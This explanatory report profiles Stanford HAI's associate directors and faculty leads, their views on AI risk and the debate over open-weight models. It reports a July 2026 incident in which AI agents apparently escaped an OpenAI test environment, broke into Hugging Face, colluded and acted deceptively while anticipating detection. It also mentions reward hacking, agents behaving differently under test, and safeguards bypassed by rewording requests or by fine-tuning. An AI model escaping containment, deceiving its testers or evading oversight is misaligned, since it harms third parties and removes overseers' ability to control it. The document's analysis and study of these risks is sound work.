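# Stanford HAI's associate directors and faculty leads and their positions on AI risk

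## Who holds these posts at Stanford HAI and what the posts involve

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) funds AI research in all seven of Stanford University's schools, runs its own research centers, trains policymakers and executives, and publishes on AI policy. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, James Landay and Christopher Manning founded it in 2019 with the philosopher John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost. A director now runs it with a group of professors called associate directors. HAI has no common position on how dangerous AI is, so each professor's view on the matter is their own.

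In Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), Li and Etchemendy trace the idea for the institute to a conversation in Li's driveway in the summer of 2016. Li complained that the people building AI nearly all came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that too few were philosophers, historians or behavioral scientists. That concern explains the unusual mix of people in HAI's leadership, which has at various times included an English professor, a composer of laptop music and a scholar of spy agencies.

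Much of HAI's influence inside Stanford comes from its grants. It had given out $45 million by the time of its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), and $60 million by May 2026. The largest awards are the Hoffman-Yee grants, which LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Michelle Yee fund. In the report's cohort, six teams received $500,000 each, and four of them later received another $1 million to $2 million. Smaller seed grants go to early and speculative work. A third program gives out cloud computing credits donated by Microsoft and Google, worth $1.8 million in 2023–24.

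Every proposal goes through faculty review and an Ethics and Society Review, in which reviewers consider how the research might harm society before HAI releases the money. In surveys and interviews, 58% of researchers felt that the ethics review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Their willingness is weaker evidence than the 58% figure, since they were applying for funds.

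HAI's centers matter more than its grants for the debate about risk. The Center for Research on Foundation Models opened in 2021 under the computer scientist Percy Liang. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. According to Stanford HAI's *About*, the center started a public testing program for language models in 2022 and an index of how much developers disclose about their models in 2023. HAI also houses economist Erik Brynjolfsson's Stanford Digital Economy Lab, publishes the AI Index (an annual statistical report on the state of the field), and runs a boot camp on AI for congressional staff. The Stanford AI Lab joined forces with HAI in 2025.

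The institute has had close ties to industry from the start. Hoffman chaired its first advisory council, which included Jeff Dean of Google, Kevin Scott of Microsoft and Eric Schmidt of Alphabet. Adams lists all the members in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*.

### The merger of May 2026

On 4 May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with Stanford Data Science, which the statistician Emmanuel Candès had launched and led. The combined institute kept the HAI name. Landay, who had co-directed HAI with Li and Etchemendy, became its sole director. Li became special advisor on AI to Stanford's president and now co-chairs the advisory council with John Hennessy, a former president of the university. Etchemendy stayed on as a senior fellow and advisor. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026) reports these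 changes and puts HAI's network at more than 400 scholars.

Stanford Data Science brought to the merger a computing cluster called Marlowe and research centers in fields such as astrophysics and causal inference. In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026), Landay explained the merger by saying that AI had changed daily life faster than the founders expected, which left less time to shape it. He wants research teams of 20 to 30 people, including professional engineers, instead of the usual five-person laboratory. He also wants openness, including open models, to be the institute's defining commitment.

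### What an associate director does

An associate director is a Stanford professor who helps lead HAI while keeping a department post. When two were appointed in 2019, *HAI Welcomes New Associate Directors* (Stanford HAI, 2019) listed their duties as drawing in faculty and students, contributing to HAI's research and programs, and dealing with government, industry and civil society in their areas of expertise. Stanford HAI (2023) later described the work as helping to manage the institute's strategic direction, leading events, and giving time to journalists and policymakers. The 2023 appointments were for three years.

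The post gives its holders a platform and influence over what HAI emphasizes. Neither announcement gives them authority over what other professors study or publish, or a mandate to speak for the institute on AI risk. Landay and Russell Wald, the executive director, handle day-to-day management. Wald took charge of the research, education, policy and corporate programs as deputy director in 2023.

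A senior fellow is a professor with a standing HAI appointment, who may also be an associate director. HAI had 22 senior fellows in February 2025. "Faculty lead" is a convenient term for a professor who is not an associate director but is a senior fellow or heads an HAI center or program. Liang is a faculty lead. He heads the center that tests foundation models, so he has been more directly involved in HAI's work on them than most associate directors.

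### The roster and its dates

Twelve professors appeared under the heading of associate directors in Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* on 25 November 2026.

| Associate director | Field | Time in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Russ Altman | Biomedical data science | Since March 2019 |
| Emma Brunskill | Computer science | Began after February 2025 |
| Erik Brynjolfsson | Economics | Began after February 2025 |
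| Emmanuel Candès | Mathematics and statistics | Since the merger of May 2026 |
| Daniel E. Ho | Law and political science | December 2019 to November 2023; back by July 2026 |
| Ramesh Johari | Management science and engineering | Began after February 2025 |
| Mykel Kochenderfer | Aeronautics and astronautics | Began after February 2025 |
| Rob Reich | Political theory and ethics of technology | March 2019 to November 2023; back by September 2026 |
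| Chiara Sabatti | Biomedical data science and statistics | Began after February 2025 |
| Ge Wang | Music and computer science | Since November 2023 |
| Risa Wechsler | Physics and astrophysics | Began after February 2025 |
| Amy Zegart | Political science and intelligence studies | Since November 2023 |

The group has turned over quickly. HAI opened in March 2019 with six associate directors: Altman, Landay, Manning, Reich, the economist Susan Athey and the physicist Surya Ganguli. Ho and Michele Elam, a professor of English, joined that December. In November 2023 Ho, Elam and Reich stepped down to senior fellow, and Wang, Zegart and the law professor Julian Nyarko joined. By February 2025 Stanford HAI's *Leadership* listed seven names: Altman, Ganguli, Manning, Nyarko, Wang, Zegart and the radiologist Curtis Langlotz. Of those seven, only Altman, Wang and Zegart remain on the November 2026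 list.

Candès is the only one of the nine others whose appointment HAI announced with a date. Johari and Wechsler probably joined the same way, since Johari co-directs a causal science center that Stanford Data Science started and Wechsler directs an astrophysics institute that partnered with Stanford Data Science. The appointments of the rest can be dated only to the period between the two rosters.

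Ho seems to have returned as associate director between June 2025, when HAI called him a senior fellow, and July 2026, when it called him an associate director. Stanford HAI's *Daniel E. Ho* collects both news items. These labels are weak evidence, though, because another HAI item called him a senior fellow again in November 2026, when he was on the list. Reich's case is similar. He was a senior fellow in February 2025, and HAI called him an associate director when it published his September 2026 paper on California's transparency rules for AI developers. An undated profile, Stanford University's *Rob Reich*, lists him as "former associate director", which fits the years between his two periods in the post.

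The status of Manning, Ganguli and Nyarko is less clear. All three have the title of associate director in HAI's people directory but are missing from the list of associate directors on the same page. Manning and Ganguli began in March 2019, and Nyarko began in November 2023. HAI has not announced a departure for any of them.

The list is probably more accurate than the directory. HAI must have revised the list after the merger, because Candès is on it, and HAI is slow to correct individuals' titles. In May 2026, Stanford HAI's *Christopher Manning* still described him as director of the Stanford AI Lab, a job he had already left. Nyarko's three-year term would also have run out in November 2026, though Wang and Zegart started on the same day and are still listed. If the list is right, the three are former associate directors who remain senior fellows, and their terms ended after February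 2025. But the directory also has Candès's new title, so somebody has been updating it, and the question stays open until HAI confirms which is right.

HAI made Michael Bernstein a senior fellow on 3 February 2025, and he is not on any of its rosters of associate directors.

### Five professors and their fields

Altman is the only one of the original six who is on the 2019, 2025 and 2026 rosters. He holds professorships in bioengineering, genetics, medicine and biomedical data science. He uses AI to study how genetic differences between people change their response to a medicine, and to work out what a drug does in the body. Stanford HAI (2026) announced that he joined the AI Index steering committee in January 2026.

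Manning works on natural language processing, which means getting computers to handle human language. He began using neural networks for this in 2010, well before they dominated the field. His work on word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), attention and machine translation helped lead to today's chatbots. He also founded Stanford's language processing group and was an early advocate of open-source software in the field. He received the IEEE John von Neumann Medal in 2024.

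Reich is a political theorist who studied philanthropy, democracy and education before turning to technology. He wrote *System Error* (2021), on where large technology companies went wrong, with the computer scientist Mehran Sahami and the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, and he directed Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society for eight years. In 2024–25 he took public service leave to be senior advisor to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body for testing advanced AI, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. He is the only one of the five who has worked inside a government agency devoted to AI safety.

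Ho is a lawyer with a doctorate from Harvard who studies how government agencies work and how to regulate well. He directs the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which builds and tests AI tools with public bodies such as the Internal Revenue Service and the Environmental Protection Agency. One of its models helped Santa Clara County find racist clauses in old property deeds. Ho has advised the White House as a member of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, and the Department of Labor on responsible AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Daniel E. Ho*. His research also helped turn HAI's plan for a national pool of computing power and data for researchers into a bill in Congress. He is also interested in adverse-event reporting, a system for collecting reports of harm after a product is in use, as regulators do for drugs.

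Bernstein is a computer scientist who works on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. Stanford HAI (2025) describes his research area as the design of "social, societal, and interactive technologies". He led a Hoffman-Yee project that turned social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into a ranking rule for social media feeds. In an online experiment with nearly 2,000 American partisans, the altered feed reduced political animosity without reducing engagement.

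Kochenderfer is the associate director whose research is closest to safety engineering. He helped create an international standard for aircraft collision avoidance and co-directs Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which is separate from the San Francisco nonprofit of the same name.

### Outside business interests

Several of these professors have a stake in the industry they comment on. Manning has roles at AIX Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in young AI companies, and at Moonlake, a start-up that works on AI-generated interactive worlds. His HAI biography lists neither role. Bernstein and Liang co-founded Simile, a company that uses AI agents to simulate how people will behave.

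Liang also co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for training and running open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of such a model, which are the numbers that determine its behavior. The company has more to sell when open-weight models are plentiful, which is relevant to Liang's arguments for openness but does not make them wrong.

### Terms in the debate about risk

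Existential risk from AI is the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties, that falls short of those outcomes. People who worry about either risk often have in mind recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human input.

A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months as more capable ones are released. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. For example, a chatbot that repeats dangerous instructions already available through a web search adds little marginal risk. Independent evaluation is testing of a model, or of a company's safety claims, by people the company does not control.

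## How dangerous they think advanced AI is

Among HAI's leaders, Rob Reich has expressed the most alarm about advanced AI, and Christopher Manning has been the most skeptical that it threatens human survival. Surya Ganguli worries more narrowly about how large groups of AI models behave together. Russ Altman, Michael Bernstein and Mykel Kochenderfer do research relevant to AI's dangers, but none seems to have taken a clear public position on existential risk.

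### The panel on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 22 September HAI published a panel discussion of the incident, moderated by Russell Wald. The speakers were Reich, Ganguli and Diyi Yang, a computer scientist affiliated with HAI. HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* describes agents that appeared to collude and even to sacrifice themselves for the task. They also took deceptive measures and seemed aware that people might detect them.

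Yang pointed out that researchers already knew about reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that meets its stated objective without doing what its developers wanted. The scale was new to her, with hundreds of agents working together over a long period. Researchers understand little about the incentives that shape such collective behavior.

Reich was less troubled by the coordination than by what looked like deliberate deception. He was referring to forensic reports on the incident by METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI. He added that there is no mature science for explaining what frontier models do, and concluded, "I think we have genuine cause for concern." If a model can deceive its testers and nobody can explain its behavior by examining its internal workings, a good test result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

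He went further in an October interview, after California's governor named him to an advisory group on AI. "We're no longer in the realm of the hypothetical," he told Pinney (2026), in *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom’s AI advisory group*. He expects such concerns to grow as agents spread through people's work and private lives. He considers an escape-proof test environment a "band-aid" and would rather speed up the science of measuring what AI systems can do. His remarks are about dangerous systems and public security, and he did not put a probability on human extinction.

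Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the incident has been misread. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the break-in. She argues that talk of autonomous machines benefits OpenAI by shifting responsibility away from the company and making its models look powerful. If she is right, the escape is poor evidence that agents could get out of a well-built environment. Her argument does less to answer Reich's main worry, since weak containment would not explain why the agents behaved deceptively.

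The panel took place amid a wider argument about slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could catch up. According to Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, experts were also debating a "kill switch" for dangerous models, including what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it.

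The panelists thought AI's capabilities were advancing faster than the science needed to understand them, and that economic pressures and US-China rivalry would make slowing down difficult. Between them they proposed independent testing, more transparency, designs that put safety first, public oversight, and far more people and money for studying how AI behaves. Stanford HAI attributes these points to the panel as a group, so they do not show whether Reich or Ganguli would support a pause or trust a shutdown switch. Reich has agreed to advise California on an executive order that includes work on such a switch, which suggests he at least thinks the idea deserves study.

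### Ganguli on groups of models

Ganguli told the panel that language models interacting with each other could develop "whole new emergent properties", meaning behavior that no single model shows. He expects monitoring to matter more as models improve and their interactions become more complicated. He also suggested the field may need a new physics of agents, which he has helped start.

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng et al., 2026), which Ganguli co-wrote, studied more than 10,000 simulated groups of language-model agents. A typical group had 32 agents, each with its own persona and friendly or unfriendly ties to some of the others. The agents considered a question with two possible answers, then exchanged short messages for eight rounds and revised their opinions. Some questions were mathematics problems, and others were political statements to agree or disagree with.

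Most groups began with weak opinions and grew more convinced as they talked. This helped on mathematics, where majorities that started out wrong switched to the correct answer more often than the reverse. On politics, discussion often pushed groups to the right. The researchers think interaction can amplify biases the agents inherit from the underlying model.

To explain these patterns, they adapted the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. In a magnet each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbors. In the simplest version of the analogy, agent *i* holds an opinion *s*ᵢ of +1 or −1, and the pressure on it is:

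*h*ᵢ + Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ

Here *h*ᵢ is the agent's own leaning. *J*ᵢⱼ is positive for a friendly tie, negative for an unfriendly one and zero if the two agents do not communicate. The higher the total, the more likely the agent is to choose +1. A "temperature" sets how random the choice is. Below a critical temperature, social pressure outweighs randomness and the group settles into a firm consensus or opposing camps.

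The groups in the experiments were below that temperature. Friendly ties had more influence than unfriendly ones, which favored consensus. On the mathematics problems, the agents with the correct answer had the most influence. The fitted model used only the agents' initial opinions to predict how they would change their minds, including on questions and networks it had not been fitted to.

This is good evidence for Ganguli's claim that groups need a science of their own, and it is mildly reassuring because the groups were predictable. But the agents ran on fairly small models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and could do little except vote and send messages. So the experiments are weak evidence about whether capable agents with access to computers would deceive people or escape.

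### Manning's quiet middle

In March 2023 Stanford HAI published *Generative AI HAI Perspectives*, a collection of 12 short essays. Reich wrote on education, Manning on work, Altman on synthetic patients and Daniel E. Ho on the rule of law. None of the essay titles mentioned extinction or loss of control. The public debate changed within weeks, as an open letter that same month called for a pause in training the most powerful models. In May the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

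Manning disliked how the debate was going. In a social media post that year, he described two loud groups: "AI safety", which warns of existential risk, and "AI ethics", which concentrates on harms such as discrimination and surveillance. He placed most people in AI in a quiet middle that sees large benefits and serious risks, and believes careful engineering and regulation can limit the risks, as happened with electricity, cars and planes. In June, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2023) cited Manning's view in *Existential Risk?* while explaining his own doubts about extinction, and summarized it as a claim about a "large, quiet majority" who are busy building useful software.

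Many researchers did belong to neither camp, but the majority may have been less relaxed than Manning suggested. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The comparison with cars and planes also has a weakness. Engineers made both safer by learning from crashes, and that method fails if people cannot recover from the first serious accident.

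Manning explained his views more fully in a 2025 talk at a workshop on language model safety. According to a listener, he looked for a path between careless building and paralyzing fear. His example of carelessness was a speech in Paris that February in which Vice President JD Vance promised that the US government would not hold back AI. His example of fear was *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humanity could lose control of AI by the end of 2027.

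Manning sorted the risks by what can be done about them. Developers can work on some of them directly. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps, but users can get around it by rewording or combining their attacks, and there are too many combinations to block. A model may therefore never be completely safe from such attacks. Manning could accept that if ordinary users rarely saw harmful material, and he thought much of the control had to come after the model produced its output. He also discussed models that confidently state falsehoods. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences can reward flattery over truth. One training method had cut such errors by more than half.

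He thought researchers should discuss the risk of social instability much more. As AI gets cheaper and does more work, owners of capital earn higher returns while workers lose jobs faster than they can find new ones. Wealth then concentrates among people who are already rich, which could lead to unrest, populist uprisings and violence. This danger is serious even if no AI system escapes human control.

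Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that machines built to replace people, rather than help them, weaken workers' bargaining power and concentrate wealth and political power. Stanford HAI's *AI's Future Is Still a Choice* quotes him as saying in November 2026 that he had never seen "such a gap between the capabilities and what's actually on the ground". He was talking about how slowly organizations adopt AI, not about catastrophic risk.

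In the talk, Manning dismissed existential risk. He thought forecasts like *AI 2027* repeated old themes from science fiction. He did not expect a singularity, a sudden runaway improvement in AI, in this decade or the next. He thought it might never happen, and that any such change would take decades. He criticized technology executives for overestimating language models, but also the AI researcher Yann LeCun for underestimating them.

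That timetable matters a great deal because slow progress would give engineers and governments time to fix what goes wrong. Part of his evidence was that coding assistants made junior programmers about 26% faster and helped senior ones only a little. That evidence is now out of date, since by July 2026 hundreds of agents could sustain a joint attack on a company's systems. It is unclear whether the incident changed his mind.

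### Altman, biology and AI100

Many people fear that the worst misuse of AI will be in Altman's field, because a capable model might help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Amodei, for example, lists bioterrorism among the main risks. Altman's research qualifies him to judge how realistic this threat is, but he does not appear to have published a clear estimate. His HAI commentaries have been about AI's opportunities. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open model in early 2025, he told Stanford HAI that academics could now inspect and improve on such systems independently. His interest in AI for medicine does not show that he thinks the biological risk is small.

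Altman was also the first faculty director of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which began in 2014. HAI now houses the study, for which a panel of experts assesses the state of AI every five years. The panel reaches its own conclusions, so they don't show what Altman believes.

The third report came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel, which included the computer scientists Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that several of the report's 12 takeaways are about harm, on subjects from weapons to deepfakes. One is that AI systems have found serious security flaws in code. The panel also warned that data center construction was straining energy and freshwater supplies, and that the public had little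 say in how companies build AI.

The panel thought that developers were running short of new, high-quality data and that the computing power for frontier models cost too much. It still expected progress, with the next advances coming from better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. The panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

### Bernstein's simulated people

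The risks in Bernstein's research come from AI that imitates people convincingly. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park, Bernstein, Percy Liang and colleagues put 25 agents in a simulated small town. Each agent kept a written record of its experiences, looked up the most recent, important and relevant entries, and periodically drew broader conclusions from them to use in making plans. When the researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, the agents spread the invitations and several turned up on time.

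The next project simulated real individuals. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Bernstein and colleagues had an AI interviewer question 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to answer surveys as that person would. The participants took the same surveys twice, two weeks apart, so the researchers could measure how consistent their answers were.

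On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the agents matched participants' answers about 69% of the time, while participants matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The headline result, that the agents were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves, is the first figure divided by the second. Agents given only a person's demographic details scored 71% on the same scale. The interview-based agents were less accurate at predicting people's choices in economic games, scoring 66%.

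The researchers warned that people could become emotionally attached to agents, or use them for deepfakes, misinformation and persuasion tailored to an individual. Designers and policymakers might also consult simulated people when they should ask real ones. Agents based on real interviews could reveal what someone said in confidence or attribute false statements to them, so the team restricted access to the individual agents. Greater accuracy makes these dangers worse, because someone could use a good simulation of a person to practice manipulating them. Bernstein has a commercial interest in the technology through Simile, and he appears to have published no view on existential risk.

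### Kochenderfer's search for rare failures

Kochenderfer treats safety as a problem of finding failures before they happen, which is hard when failures are rare. If an aircraft system fails once in a billion flight hours, random simulation would need about a billion simulated hours to produce one failure.

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used a learning algorithm to search for failures in a simulation. The algorithm controls disturbances, such as how pilots respond. It is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for relying on unlikely events, so it looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Engineers can then study and fix that failure. The team used the method to look for near collisions in a prototype of a new aircraft collision avoidance system.

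The approach works well when engineers have an exact definition of failure and a realistic simulator. Both are hard to get for a general-purpose AI agent that can write code and use the internet. Such an agent may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, which aircraft software does not do. Kochenderfer's methods can still help with well-defined parts of the problem, but they do not show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

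### Signatures on public statements

Three public statements have given researchers a chance to take a position on these risks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety published its statement that May, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed. In October 2025 a third statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

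It is unconfirmed whether any of the HAI professors discussed here signed one of these open letters. A missing name would not prove disagreement, because someone can take the risk of extinction seriously and still think a six-month pause is unworkable, and some academics do not sign open letters at all.

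## Whether powerful models should be released openly

Percy Liang and James Landay are HAI's strongest advocates of openness. In two papers, from 2023 and 2024, Liang, Daniel E. Ho and their co-authors argued that there was little good evidence for restricting open-weight models. The papers' evidence came from models much weaker than today's open-weight models. Rob Reich has favored a more cautious approach in which developers widen access in stages, and Liang co-wrote that proposal too.

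### What a developer gives up

A company that offers a model only through its own service can watch how people use it, block someone who misuses it, and withdraw it. A company that publishes the weights gives up that control. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers and disable its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. If the company later discovers a danger, it can take down the original download but cannot recall the copies.

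The same loss of control makes open-weight models useful. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can study the model's internal workings. They can also repeat an experiment years later, which is hard with closed models because companies keep retiring them. Some research also needs a model without safety filters. Joon Sung Park, Bernstein's co-author on the simulated town, used such models to simulate human behavior, including toxic speech.

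In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, the first of the two papers by Ho and Liang, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) added that open models spread power, because a few companies no longer decide alone what AI may be used for. A version of the paper later appeared in *Science*. The team also found that open developers disclosed more, citing the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Liang's center started in 2023. The index scored ten major developers on their disclosures about each part of a model's supply chain, and those that published weights scored 20 percentage points higher on average than the rest.

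That gap may not hold for the mostly Chinese companies that now lead in open-weight models. None of the 16 notable open releases in Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative requires to call a system open source.

### The marginal-risk method

The second paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), has 25 authors and sets out a six-step method for judging how much risk an open model adds. One of its worked examples is the use of AI to automatically find security flaws in software.

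1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to governments.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Attackers had also used automated tools for years, such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with unusual inputs until it fails.
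3. Describe the existing defenses. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything. They search their own code with the same tools and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. The team knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably spot this misuse, since a criminal and a security engineer may ask a model the same questions.
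5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. Defenders can use language models too, and researchers had already used them to make a popular fuzzer test more code.
6. State the assumptions. The team assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not tip the balance sharply toward attackers.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low in early 2024. But the same team found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had made such pictures much easier for amateurs to produce, many of the models could run on a phone, and the pictures had already harmed real people.

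On biological weapons, Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that the "dangerous" information in chatbots' answers was also on Wikipedia. An attacker would still need laboratory skill and equipment to make a pathogen. They suggested that governments might do more good by intervening at later steps in making a weapon, for example by having companies screen customers who order genetic sequences.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The biosecurity study, by Gopal and colleagues, described a threat but not the existing risk, and it offered no evidence that open models increased that risk. Kapoor's team stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. That caution is especially important for the biosecurity study because Gopal and colleagues were asking about future models. Evidence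 that the chatbots of 2023 added little to a web search could not answer their question.

The method has other limits, most of which its designers acknowledged. It does not weigh the benefits of release against the risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It deals with deliberate misuse, and the team explicitly left out AI takeover scenarios, so a low score is not evidence that existential risk from loss of control is low.

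### Why some rules fall harder on open developers

Ho, Liang and their co-authors also warned that a rule written to treat all developers alike can still hurt open ones more. If a law made developers liable for the harm people do with their models, a closed developer could limit its exposure by monitoring users and blocking abuse, but an open developer would be liable for what strangers do with altered copies it cannot monitor.

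Watermarking, which hides a signal in text or images to mark them as AI-generated, raises a similar problem. The methods available for language models in 2023 did not survive fine-tuning, so an open developer could not promise that its model's output would carry a watermark. Developers who publish their training data are also easier to sue for copyright infringement than those who hide it, even if both used the same material.

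These burdens are real, but they do not show that the rules would be wrong. Open developers would struggle to comply because they have given up control of their models, which is also the source of the risk. A legislator could reasonably want them to bear some of the consequences of that choice. The objection is stronger against watermarking duties, which an open developer may have no technical way to meet.

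### The 2022 proposal for a review board

In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, Liang, Bommasani, Reich and the philosopher Kathleen Creel argued in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that companies should not each decide alone how to release their models, by which they meant giving outside researchers access. They worried that a single company could harm everyone by releasing something unsafe, and that companies would waste time rediscovering the same dangers if they did not share what they knew.

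They divided the decision into what to release, to whom, when and how. A developer might begin by letting trusted colleagues query a model, then admit researchers who apply, and only later give the public access. Each step would depend on conditions, such as allowing enough time for analysis and meeting a safety standard. The developer would also have to maintain the release and give users a way to report failures.

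A review board would help with the decisions. A company would announce which models it was willing to share, and researchers would submit short proposals explaining what access they needed and what harm their work might do. At least three board members, including the developer, would review each proposal. The board would make a recommendation, but the developer would make the final decision, and the public could see when it went against the board's advice. The team hoped that norms would develop from many such decisions, much as case law does.

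The board was based partly on the Ethics and Society Review, which HAI uses for its own grants. Bernstein, Manning and Ho all gave feedback on the proposal, but this does not mean they endorsed it. The proposal's main weakness is that the board could not stop a company determined to publish its weights.

The 2022 proposal and the marginal-risk method are compatible in principle, since a board could ask for a marginal-risk assessment before recommending wider access. They differ on what to do when evidence is scarce. In 2022 Liang and his co-authors treated uncertainty about future models as a reason for caution, and warned that open release might become unacceptable even if it was acceptable at the time. In 2023 and 2024 Liang, Ho and their co-authors wanted better evidence of harm before governments intervened. Part of the difference is that the board would be voluntary, while the later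 papers were about law. Wanting researchers to be careful and lawmakers to wait for evidence is consistent, but it relies on researchers actually being careful.

Reich, who was not an author of either later paper, has doubts about that. In his March 2025 talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, he called AI an immature discipline with weak professional norms. He compared it with biology, where leading researchers called for a voluntary ban on editing human embryos soon after the discovery of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. When a Chinese scientist broke that norm, journals and conferences excluded him. Reich said he was still waiting to hear of an AI developer who had suffered professionally for breaking a norm without breaking the law.

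He did not discuss open-weight models in the talk. But a review board without legal powers would rely on this kind of professional pressure, so his diagnosis gives reason to doubt that one would achieve much soon. On the podcast Pretrained, he has also criticized Silicon Valley's use of the phrase "democratizing AI". That fits the 2022 proposal, according to which democracy requires fair collective decision-making as well as broad access.

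### The argument in 2026

Open-weight models have come much closer to the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that in 2024 the research group Epoch AI put them 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. Mozilla reports that by September 2026 Epoch put the average gap at about four months, though the two estimates may not be strictly comparable.

The gap in hacking ability is similar. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. If that lag holds, by about February 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as the best closed models of July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

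The 2024 analysis of software flaws needs redoing in light of this, because it relied on the absence of known misuse and on defenders continuing to have better tools than attackers. Defenders with access to the best closed models still have a head start of only a few months. That may be enough for a large technology company to find and fix the flaws in its software. It helps a small organization much less if it runs old software that nobody updates.

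The result also depends more than it used to on what an open model is compared with. A model that can plan and carry out an attack adds a lot of risk compared with a search engine. It may add no new ability compared with a closed model, but nobody can monitor it or cut off its users. It may add almost nothing compared with the open-weight models people already have, but this comparison is the most misleading because the small risks added by each release can add up to a large one.

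Most evaluations still make no systematic comparison of this kind, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A comparison made on release day can also become outdated, since users may later fine-tune away more of a model's safeguards. The framework reserves the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the closed frontier, so a model that trails the frontier by four months could miss that testing and still be very dangerous.

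Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defenses improved, so none of this refutes their method. But their 2024 results cannot justify releasing a model in 2026.

### The July letter and Landay's answer

In July 2026, as officials in Washington considered restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft organized an open letter defending open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares them to the open-source software that runs most of the internet. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. On safety, the signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while many people can examine an open model and fix its weaknesses.

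Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, though he said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights.

Companies and other organizations signed the letter, so it does not show what individual HAI professors think. Landay, however, responded to it in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, published on 4 August 2026. He agreed with the instinct behind the letter but thought it did not go far enough. People can download an open-weight model without learning how its developer built it or what data went into it. "That's not an open model," he said. "That's open distribution." According to Air Street Press, Liang has made the same point, calling access to weights only a partial improvement.

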